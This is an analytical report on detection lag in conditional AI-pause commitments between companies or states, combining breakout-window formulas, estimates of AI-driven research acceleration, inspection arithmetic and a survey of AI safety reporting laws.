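# Detection lag and the speed of AI-driven acceleration in conditional commitments between AI rivals

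## What a conditional commitment requires of detection

In AI governance, a conditional commitment is a promise to slow, pause or limit AI development that binds only while rivals do the same, or only once a stated condition holds. AI companies have discussed such promises among themselves, and researchers have proposed them for states, chiefly the United States and China. A party that keeps its promise is safe only if it can detect a rival's breach early enough to respond. How early depends on how fast the rival can pull ahead, which could be very fast if AI systems do AI research.

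In a hypothetical case, two developers of about equal ability agree in January not to train stronger models. On 1 March one of them secretly resumes training. In May the other hears rumours that it cannot confirm. On 1 July it obtains evidence that it trusts and decides to restart its own training. But its researchers have moved to other projects and its chips are serving customers, so the restart takes until 1 September.

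The secret restart is a **breakout**, an open or secret move by one party to gain a lead by advancing faster than the commitment allows. The four months from March to July are the **detection lag**, the time from the start of a breakout until the rival holds evidence it trusts enough to act on, so the rumours in May do not end it. July and August are the **response time**, which runs from trusted evidence until the response takes effect. The total of six months was quick enough only if it was shorter than the **breakout window**, the time from the start of the breakout until a response can no longer restore the rival's position.

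The **timeliness test** requires detection lag plus response time to be shorter than the breakout window. If the window in this case is nine months, the developer that kept its word restarts with three months to spare. If the window is five months, that developer gets its evidence a month before the window closes, which is too late because restarting takes longer than a month. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a US-China style pause, formalizes essentially the same condition.

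The same test applies to companies and states, but detection and response work differently for each. A company learns about a rival company from auditors, departing staff and released products, and it responds mostly by restarting work. A government relies on inspections and intelligence, and it may need a political decision before any laboratory acts.

### Why the window can shrink while the lag does not

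AI research automation is the use of AI systems to design, train and test new AI systems. A laboratory can use its best model to write code, run experiments and check results for the next model. The next model is better at the same work, so the one after it takes less time to build. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, believes it has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build its successors. This is one insider's judgement, and other insiders may interpret the same period differently.

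The breakout window shrinks as a project's **speed-up factor** rises. This factor is the number of months of ordinary AI progress the project makes in one calendar month. Suppose a lead worth twelve months of ordinary progress would be decisive, and the honest party makes no progress while it is unaware. At a factor of one, the breakout window is twelve months. At a factor of four, it is three months, so the four-month detection lag in the example above would be too long even if the response were immediate.

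The factor would also rise during the breakout, so the early months would be misleading. In Gan's scenario, AI progress at full speed takes 18 months to go from systems that automate machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. An observer with an accurate reading at month twelve would see less than half the progress completed and might wrongly conclude that there was plenty of time. Gan took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes AI scenarios, so the figures are illustrations rather than measurements.

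Hardware growth can also shorten the window. A pause on training does not by itself stop anyone from buying chips, so a party that breaks out late in a pause has more computing power than it had at the start, even though the capability gap between the two sides has not changed. In Gan's calibration, the time a trailing country needs to overtake a paused leader falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to under six months two years later.

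Nothing comparable shortens the detection lag. Quarterly inspections still happen once a quarter when the laboratory's research runs four times as fast. AI tools may well speed up parts of the work, such as sifting satellite images or computer logs, but people still have to decide whether the evidence justifies abandoning an agreement, and that decision can be the slow part.

### Iklé's question

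Long before AI, arms-control specialists recognised that detecting a breach is different from undoing it. Around 1960 the American debate over a nuclear test ban centred on how to detect violations. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the research institute RAND, Iklé (1960) replied that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to gain even if caught. In *After Detection – What?*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Iklé (1961) argued that a government entering an agreement must know both that it can detect a violation and that it will be in a position to react politically, legally and militarily. A would-be violator studies how to avoid detection and how to discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction.

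*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) sets out the reactions to a violation that Iklé weighed. He expected political and economic sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and he doubted that injured governments would keep them up when other policies seemed more important. He gave world opinion little weight because "memory is so short". That left military measures, which he divided into restorative and punitive, a distinction that carries over directly to AI. *Restorative* measures bring back the situation before the agreement. They deter weakly, because a violator who escapes detection wins and one who is caught is no worse off than before: "heads you lose, tails we're even". With *punitive* measures, the injured party takes the violation as proof of hostile intent, spends more on its own forces and accepts sharper competition, so the violator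 risks ending up worse off than if it had complied.

Restarting a paused training programme is a restorative measure, and it can pass the timeliness test without deterring a rival. In Gan's model, restoration alone is enough to deter because Gan assumes that both countries prefer a joint pause to an open race, so returning to the race is itself a loss. That assumption seems reasonable for a government that takes the dangers of a race seriously. But a party that expects to win the race does not prefer a joint pause, so the threat of a prompt restart by its rival does not deter it.

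Iklé also required evidence that would "impress the public as authoritative and impartial". Roberts, writing forty years later, thought Iklé had not foreseen how hard this would be. In the "Yellow Rain" affair, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and many allies did not believe it. This is why the detection lag should be counted up to *trusted* evidence. An intelligence service may feel sure months before it can convince the ministers and allies whose consent it needs, and the breakout continues in the meantime.

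Gan cites a 1989 US government assessment on verifying START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that Washington and Moscow were then negotiating. It separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures in time. This report counts the judgement of significance as part of the detection lag, because no one will act on evidence of a breach while it might still be trivial.

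### Timely detection of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes for signs that a state is diverting material to weapons. It bases its figures for timely detection on the *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn the nuclear material it holds into the metal components of a bomb. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA assumes the worst case, in which the conversion plants exist, the state has tested its processes, perhaps on dummy components, and the non-nuclear parts of the device are ready. The estimate excludes the time needed to move the material to the plant and assemble the weapon.

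In the 2001 edition, now superseded, the IAEA said that detection time should roughly match conversion time, and it set goals, measured in months, for detecting an abrupt diversion.

| Material at the start | Conversion time (2001 and 2022) | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides, other unirradiated compounds and mixtures, or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
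| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, or thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals applied if a state had no additional protocol (an agreement that gives inspectors wider access) in force, or if the agency had not concluded that the state was free of undeclared material and activities. Otherwise, the agency could accept longer goals. The 2022 edition repeats the conversion times, but its entry on timeliness gives no figures in months. The agency now designs inspections for each state after working out the ways that state could obtain material for a weapon.

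The IAEA's 2001 goals are lax by the timeliness test. The goal for metal is at least three times the conversion time. Any rule that matches detection time to conversion time uses the whole window for detection and leaves no time to respond, except for any time that transport and assembly add, which the conversion time doesn't count. The IAEA can accept this because it hopes the risk of early detection will deter violations, and because enforcement falls to others, above all the UN Security Council. In most current proposals, the parties to an AI commitment have to enforce it themselves. They could borrow the IAEA's method, but they would first have to subtract their response time from the window and base the detection goal on what remains.

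### Where the analogy fails

The IAEA can calculate a conversion time because it has defined how much nuclear material is a concern. A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount with which it cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. AI progress has no agreed equivalent. Negotiators could count chips, the computation that goes into a training run, benchmark scores or months of lead, and each side would have reason to favour the measure that makes its own excesses look small. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and has suggested it as an aid to pacing frontier development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case before any further training. This is one company's proposal, and someone would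 still have to decide what level of perplexity is dangerous.

This choice changes the conclusion in Gan's paper, which counts a paused leader as having lost its position once a trailing country overtakes it. But in the same calibration, the leader restarts on schedule after its 36-month pause and still reaches the final milestone first. Gan concedes that if arriving first is what counts, the follower's breakout was never decisive. The same secret programme is therefore either a catastrophe or a setback for the other side, depending on a definition that the two sides have not agreed.

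The lack of an agreed quantity also makes it impossible to say when a gradual violation became a breakout, and therefore how long the detection lag has been. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a significant quantity disappears at once, from protracted diversion, in which small amounts add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. A developer could likewise exceed a limit a little at a time, with a somewhat larger experiment one month and an extra cluster of chips the next.

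The conversion times in the table stayed the same for more than twenty years because the chemistry and metallurgy behind them hardly change. A breakout window for AI, however, may shorten within the life of a single agreement. Gan gives the example of a rule that a party must detect any breakout within a year, which would suit the start of the modelled pause. But if the breakout comes at month 12, the overtaking happens 8.6 months later, so evidence that takes ten months to arrive would satisfy the rule and still be too late.

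### Commitments that raise the question now

Two AI companies already have policies that depend on knowing where rivals stand. The stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. To act on the clause, OpenAI would have to recognise that another project is ahead. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Before pausing, Anthropic would therefore have to establish that no competitor is close behind. Both companies would misjudge their position if a rival hid its project well.

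The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 is a request to governments for the means to make commitments. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Amodei, had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The think tank IFP later put the number at over 1,300 and described the aim as a capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

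Amodei's September 2026 essay proposes three steps. Anthropic took the first on its own by giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, which Amodei calls the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. The other two, limits agreed among companies in democracies and then coordination with authoritarian governments, depend on what others do. Amodei followed up in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A passage that Häggström quotes and derides as inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) commits Anthropic to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait applies whatever Anthropic's rivals do, so it is not a conditional commitment. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also decided on its own to delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model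 by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The most developed proposal for states comes from the AI Futures Project, which calls for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* reported. In Gan's account of the plan, the two countries pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040, while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. In Gan's model, installed computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, if the agreement did not cap hardware, each side would end the five-year pause with about a thousand times the computing power it had at the start.

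## Estimating how quickly a breakout could become decisive

The length of the breakout window depends on how fast the party that breaks out advances, how fast its complying rival still advances, and how large a lead is decisive. Let the breakout run at speed-up factor *s* and let the rival advance at pace *r*, both in months of ordinary progress per calendar month. After *t* months the first has gained *st* months of ordinary progress and the second *rt*, so from an equal start the lead is (*s* − *r*)*t*. If a lead of *L* months is decisive, the window closes when the lead reaches *L*:

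window = *L* / (*s* − *r*)

For a decisive lead of six months, the formula gives these windows:

| Speed-up factor *s* | Rival in a full pause (*r* = 0) | Rival not slowing down (*r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | Never closes |
| 2 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 1.2 months (about 5 weeks) | 1.5 months (6 to 7 weeks) |
| 10 | 0.6 months (18 days) | 0.67 months (20 days) |

A stricter pause shortens the window because the honest party makes less progress while its rival accelerates. If the rival moves at twice the ordinary pace, the window is three months under a full pause, four months if each side may advance at half the ordinary pace, and six months if each may continue at the ordinary pace. The choice of rule makes little difference when a breakout is fast. At ten times the ordinary pace, letting the honest party continue at the ordinary pace adds only two days compared with a full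 pause.

Rivals rarely start level. A party that is *G* months behind must close that gap before it can build a lead, so its window is (*L* + *G*) / (*s* − *r*), while a party already ahead needs to gain only the rest of *L*. If a party moves at twice the normal pace while its rival is fully paused, a follower six months behind takes six months to open a six-month lead, and a leader four months ahead takes one month. The follower therefore has to detect a breakout by the leader much sooner than the leader has to detect one by the follower.

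"Ordinary" progress also needs a fixed reference period. If AI development now runs at twice its 2025 pace, an analyst who takes 2025 as ordinary would use a speedup factor of two and a decisive lead of, say, six months. One who takes 2026 as ordinary would use a factor of one, but the same capability gap would be a lead of only three months. Both would calculate a three-month window under a full pause. Combining the 2026 factor with the 2025 lead would give six months, which is twice the correct window.

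The formula assumes a constant factor. If the factor instead starts at *s* and grows exponentially at rate *g* per month, the window under a full pause is (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gL*/*s*). If it starts at two and doubles every six months, a six-month lead takes 2.6 months to open instead of three, and a twelve-month lead takes 4.6 instead of six. Acceleration during the breakout therefore matters most if only a large lead is decisive.

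### What sets the speed-up factor

AI research gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, but better software also lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones. Which effect is stronger depends on the *returns to research effort*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time accumulated research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, their number grows in step with software efficiency, and nothing else limits them. Progress then speeds up if the returns are above one and slows down if they are below one. Each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before if the returns are 1.2, and about 19% more if they are 0.8. *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from the research organisation Forethought, also treats acceleration as a result that a feedback loop produces only under certain conditions.

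In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from past algorithmic research that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. A *software intelligence explosion* is their term for runaway progress that needs no additional chips. But humans did that research, so it is only indirect evidence of what huge numbers of AI researchers could achieve in parallel, since many of them would duplicate each other's work.

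Most new ideas also need testing, and Eth and Davidson count expensive experiments as a possible bottleneck. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power devoted to research only doubles its pace. On that assumption, a hidden project with a quarter of the chips of an open one runs at half the speed, so a factor of two falls to one and a three-month window becomes six months. Concealing its data centres probably slows a state's project in this way. A company that quietly moves chips in its known data centres from customers to research avoids this slowdown and may even speed up.

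Training time limits how often one generation of models can help build the next. Eth and Davidson note that training a system from scratch takes months, though they find possible workarounds; runs can also overlap. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Even so, the 18-day window in the table is realistic only if a developer can make large gains between full runs, for example by training an existing model further.

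People can be a bottleneck too. Suppose an engineer spends half her time coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding instantaneous but each piece of code still requires as much of the other work, she can at most double her output. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used this kind of reasoning to examine Anthropic's claims about faster coding, and noted that others at METR disagreed with his conclusion. That limit rises as AI takes over the other work too.

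### Forecasts of the takeoff

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model what happens once AI can fully automate AI research. The model's four main parameters are the initial boost to software progress, the returns to research, the diminishing returns to parallel labour, and the distance to the effective limits of software. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would be compressed into less than one year. Forethought's summary gives about a 20% chance for more than ten years of progress. These years measure total progress at recent rates, from chips and software together, but the compressed progress would come from software alone.

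In the window formula, three years of progress in one year is an average factor of three, and ten years is a factor of ten. If the rival had fully paused, a six-month lead would open in under two months in the 60% case and under 18 days in the 20% case. These probabilities are conditional on full automation, which no laboratory has announced. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. The estimate of the limits of software is especially speculative because it came mostly from interviews. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of its authors accepted that the true uncertainty about those limits was much wider than in the simulations, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

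The 18-month path in Gan's scenario starts at what the AI Futures Project calls the "automated coder". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for the end of the path about a year and a half earlier.

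In Gan's equations, the first quarter of progress along that path takes about 11 months and the last quarter about one, because Gan assumes that research becomes ten times as productive for the same computing power. A breakout that begins when AI first automates coding could therefore take most of a year to gain what a later breakout gains in a month.

Kokotajlo's dates rely heavily on METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. He and Lifland now think the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. He calculates that, at 80% success, extrapolating METR's trend gives horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own research tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios for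 *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, are 111 and 114.

This is a serious objection to the forecast dates, but the length of the delay depends on whether the gap is fixed or growing. If real-world horizons doubled every four months, a fixed 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about five doublings, or 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. If that continues, full automation could be many years off, and so could the shortest windows in the table. AI could still speed up a laboratory by a factor of two or three in the meantime, because agents that fail at most long tasks can still do many short ones.

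### Acceleration measured in 2026

The best independent measurement so far covers one company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. As The Indian Express reported, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that growth in training compute did not cause it.

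thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's overall estimate that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Six weeks earlier, by the same account, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with that model. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the new report that Anthropic had already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration."

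These figures deserve some caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". Staff who use the most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Other bottlenecks, or exaggeration by staff, could explain why this is so much larger than the twofold gain for the company. METR (2026) had warned in May, in a review of an Anthropic risk report, that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

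Faster progress doesn't prove that AI is driving a feedback loop, either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90% to April 2024, and links it to more reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The public frontier then settled into a steady pace, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024. A single invention can thus nearly double the pace and leave it there. If the acceleration at Anthropic is of that kind, the speedup will stay near a factor of two, whereas a feedback loop would keep raising it.

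In an amateur analysis, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well, though there are few data points. If progress does come in jumps, one successful training run could produce a large part of a decisive lead at once, and an estimate based on an average factor would overstate the time available.

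OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller acceleration. Its internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 1.2 times Epoch AI's 14 points a year. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, and the versions of the index may differ too.

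The index is one of several measures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models. OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

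People still supplied nearly all the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. Pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and one credited Codex with key insights. This is weak evidence of a change, but the change would affect how researchers choose what to try, a bottleneck that faster coding doesn't remove.

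Use of the agents has grown much faster than their capability. OpenAI reported in September that the median researcher was using just over $600 of computing a day at list prices in mid-August. By October the figure was $2,400. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that such figures alone do not show that scientific progress has sped up.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If research pace grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, losing 30% of it would cut the pace by about 16%. The agents would then speed up research by a factor of about 1.2, which matches the estimate from the index. The match may be a coincidence, because the staff answered a hypothetical question and the square-root relationship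 is an assumption.

Another series from OpenAI, its perplexity figures, suggests faster progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads them as showing little improvement in base models in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a huge leap to GPT-6.2 and a further gain in an unreleased model. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Perplexity also doesn't capture the gains from later training, which on thezvi's reading produced almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

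The table below converts these estimates into windows for a decisive lead of six months.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed-up factor | Rival in a full pause | Rival at the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal index against Epoch AI's trend | 1.2 | 5 months | Almost 3 years |
| METR on Anthropic, low end | 1.3 | 4.6 months | 20 months |
| METR on Anthropic, central estimate | 2 | 3 months | 6 months |
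| METR on Anthropic, high end | 3 | 2 months | 3 months |
| Davidson and Houlden, about 60% likely after full automation | Over 3 | Under 2 months | Under 3 months |
| Davidson and Houlden, about 20% likely after full automation | Over 10 | Under 18 days | Under 20 days |

Under a full pause, all the 2026 measurements give a window of two to about five months, so the disagreement between OpenAI's and METR's figures matters less than it first appears. It matters a great deal if the rival may continue at the ordinary pace, because the window could then be three months or almost three years.

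The top four rows come from American companies working openly with enormous computing resources, so a hidden state project could be slower. In Gan's calibration, the trailing country's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date, and most of its early progress comes from absorbing the leader's discoveries.

The estimates may also become outdated quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even the public models' abilities in AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. How soon outsiders could notice a further rise is a separate problem.

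### How large a lead is decisive

No measurement can settle the size of *L*, because it depends on what the leader could do with its lead.

A short lead in **cyber offence** might be decisive, because a model that finds software flaws faster than the rival can repair them is useful as soon as it works. Its owner could steal the rival's models or disable its data centres, and so block the restart on which the commitment depends. However, a hacking advantage tends to expire, so the attacker would have to do lasting damage before it does. Defenders repair flaws once they see an attack, and their own models can help them even if they are a few months older than the attacker's.

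**Military use** probably requires a longer lead, because armed forces have to build weapons, test them and train people to use them, and better models speed up only some of that work. If AI progress is near its ordinary pace, a rival might close a six-month lead in models before the leader had fielded many weapons that used it. If progress is ten times faster, six months bring five years of ordinary progress, and the leader could gain a much larger advantage before its first weapon was ready.

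The strongest case for a small *L* is that a lead in reaching superhuman research can grow by itself. Suppose two projects follow the same accelerating path, with one two months behind the other. The gap is worth two months of ordinary progress when both advance at the ordinary rate, and 20 months when both advance at ten times that rate. Even if the honest party restarts promptly and stays exactly two months behind, the capability gap could still widen tenfold.

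Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of where further software progress could lead. If software became a million times more efficient, 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, might become 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking at 120 times human speed. A project that reached that point even a few weeks before its rivals would have an extraordinary advantage during those weeks.

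The advantage may not last, for two main reasons. First, discoveries leak. In Gan's calibration, the trailing country initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work. A secret project would leak less, so leaks would protect the honest party less in a breakout than in an ordinary race. Second, software has limits, and the leader slows down first as it approaches them, which lets its rival catch up. Neither argument holds if the leader uses its temporary advantage to do something irreversible.

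Gan models how the size of a decisive lead affects whether countries can deter each other from cheating. In the model, two countries with equal capability and computing power both pause at the automated-coder stage. Gan varies the lead that counts as decisive, measuring it in months of full-speed progress from that stage, which are not quite the same as the ordinary months used above. Each country will spend only a limited amount on monitoring, and in Gan's example they would pay enough to deter cheating only if the decisive lead is at least 6.89 months.

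| Decisive lead | Window at the start of the pause | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| None (merely passing the rival) | None | Never |
| 6 months | 6 months | Never |
| 9 months | 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months (the whole path to superhuman research) | 18 months | 22.8 |

The pause eventually fails in every row because computing power keeps growing during the pause, which shortens the window. The payoffs and monitoring costs are invented, so the dates mean little in themselves. But changing the decisive lead from six months to nine is enough to make a short agreement possible where there was none. Two governments with identical intelligence about each other could disagree about whether a pause is possible simply because one worries about cyberattacks and the other about superhuman research.

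A cautious government would set *L* by the use it fears most, since a rival can choose how to exploit its lead. If the government fears that a three-month lead could be decisive and assumes a factor of three, its window under a full pause is one month. If it thinks that only a twelve-month lead is decisive and uses METR's low estimate of 1.3, its window is about nine months.

A lead probably has to be larger to be decisive between companies in the same country than between hostile states. A company that is ahead can win customers and hire its rivals' staff, but it cannot lawfully sabotage their data centres, and the government can intervene if it becomes too powerful. Companies might therefore tolerate a breakout that would alarm a foreign government. Companies that make an agreement across borders would have much less of that protection, because each government might treat its own company's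 lead as a national advantage.

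## Measuring the lag of audits and company disclosures

A declared project is one that the other side knows about and may check under agreed rules. (Finding undeclared projects is mostly a job for intelligence services.) The detection lag for a declared project depends on how often someone checks, how likely a check is to miss a breakout, how long the checkers take to process what they find, and how long the finding takes to reach the rival. The evidence on all four factors comes almost entirely from American companies, because no states yet inspect each other's AI projects under an agreement.

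### The arithmetic of inspections

Suppose inspectors visit a laboratory at a regular interval *I*, each visit has a chance *q* of catching a breakout in progress, and the inspectors then need a time *p* to process the evidence. A breakout that starts at a random moment runs for *I*/2 on average before the next visit. Inspectors need 1/*q* visits on average to catch it, just as a coin needs two tosses on average to come up heads. After the first visit there are therefore 1/*q* − 1 more on average, each a full interval later:

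mean lag = *I*/2 + *I*(1/*q* − 1) + *p* = *I*(1/*q* − 1/2) + *p*

If visits are quarterly, each has a 50% chance of detection, and processing takes half a month, the mean lag is 3 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 5 months. That is longer than the three-month window that METR's central estimate implies for a six-month lead under a full pause. The evidence would arrive within those three months about 42% of the time, because the first visit would have to succeed and take place in the first two and a half months. Any delay in passing the finding to the rival would add to the lag.

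The table assumes half a month of processing throughout.

| Inspections | Chance of detection per visit | Mean lag |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 50% | 5 months |
| Quarterly, but the breakout starts just after a visit | 50% | 6.5 months |
| Quarterly | 90% | 2.3 months |
| Monthly | 50% | 2 months |
| Weekly | 50% | 26 days |
| Weekly, with one quarterly inspection's work spread over 13 visits | 5% | 4.8 months |

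A weekly visit is unlikely to be as thorough as a quarterly one. If inspectors merely spread the same work over 13 weekly visits, so that a quarter's visits together still have a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the mean lag barely falls. Nearly all of the improvement to 26 days comes from doing 13 times as much inspection. Processing then accounts for 15 of the 26 days, and halving it would save about as much time as moving from weekly to daily visits.

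A party that knows the schedule would start its breakout the day after a visit, which raises the mean lag to *I*/*q* + *p*, or 6.5 months in the quarterly case. Surprise visits would remove the party's guaranteed three months without an inspection. But if they come entirely at random, averaging four a year, the mean lag is still 6.5 months because some gaps between visits are long.

The formula also assumes that each visit has an independent chance of detecting a breakout, which is probably too optimistic. False records that fool inspectors in March may well fool them again in June. In an extreme case, the first visit would still catch half of all breakouts, but later visits would never catch the rest, so the average lag would be infinite. Inspectors would do better to change their methods between visits than to repeat a method that has already missed a breakout.

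A cautious party should consider delays longer than the mean. If each visit has an independent 50% chance of detecting a breakout, one breakout in eight escapes the first three visits, and the evidence then takes at least nine and a half months to arrive. Inspectors need five visits for a 95% chance of detection, which could take 15 months on a quarterly schedule, plus processing time.

For some kinds of check, the chance of detection grows as the breakout proceeds. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model the testing of AI systems against a capability threshold, which would matter for a commitment that caps capability. Testers estimate a system's level from the most severe capability that any test detects. If the tests have a constant sensitivity *k*, the chance that they reveal that a system at level *y* has passed a limit *y*\*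 is

1 − exp(−*k*(*y* − *y*\*))

The chance that testers catch a system is zero when it reaches the limit and rises as the system moves further past it. The lag is therefore measured in AI progress. If a project advances twice as fast, testers catch it in half the calendar time, but it has gained just as much capability by then. Better tests reduce that gain. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests close to the current frontier and tests for more severe capabilities, which caps the lag. They also warn that competition between laboratories can leave the tests underdeveloped.

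### What companies must report, and to whom

Existing laws on AI safety reporting set intervals at which somebody outside a company learns what is happening inside it, though they were not written for conditional commitments. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. They send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

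The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to send similar summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, or on another schedule the office agrees to. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Illinois has a law similar to California's.

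Signatories to the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and send them to the European Commission's AI Office. Anthropic publishes its own Risk Reports, including ones in February and August 2026.

| Source of the duty | Regular reports | Incident reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
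| California, SB 53 | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | At least every six months for the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |
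| Anthropic's Risk Reports | February and August 2026 | Not applicable | The public, with redactions |

The incident deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe that it happened. They are short compared with a breakout window of several months, but they limit only *p* in the formula, not *I* or *q*.

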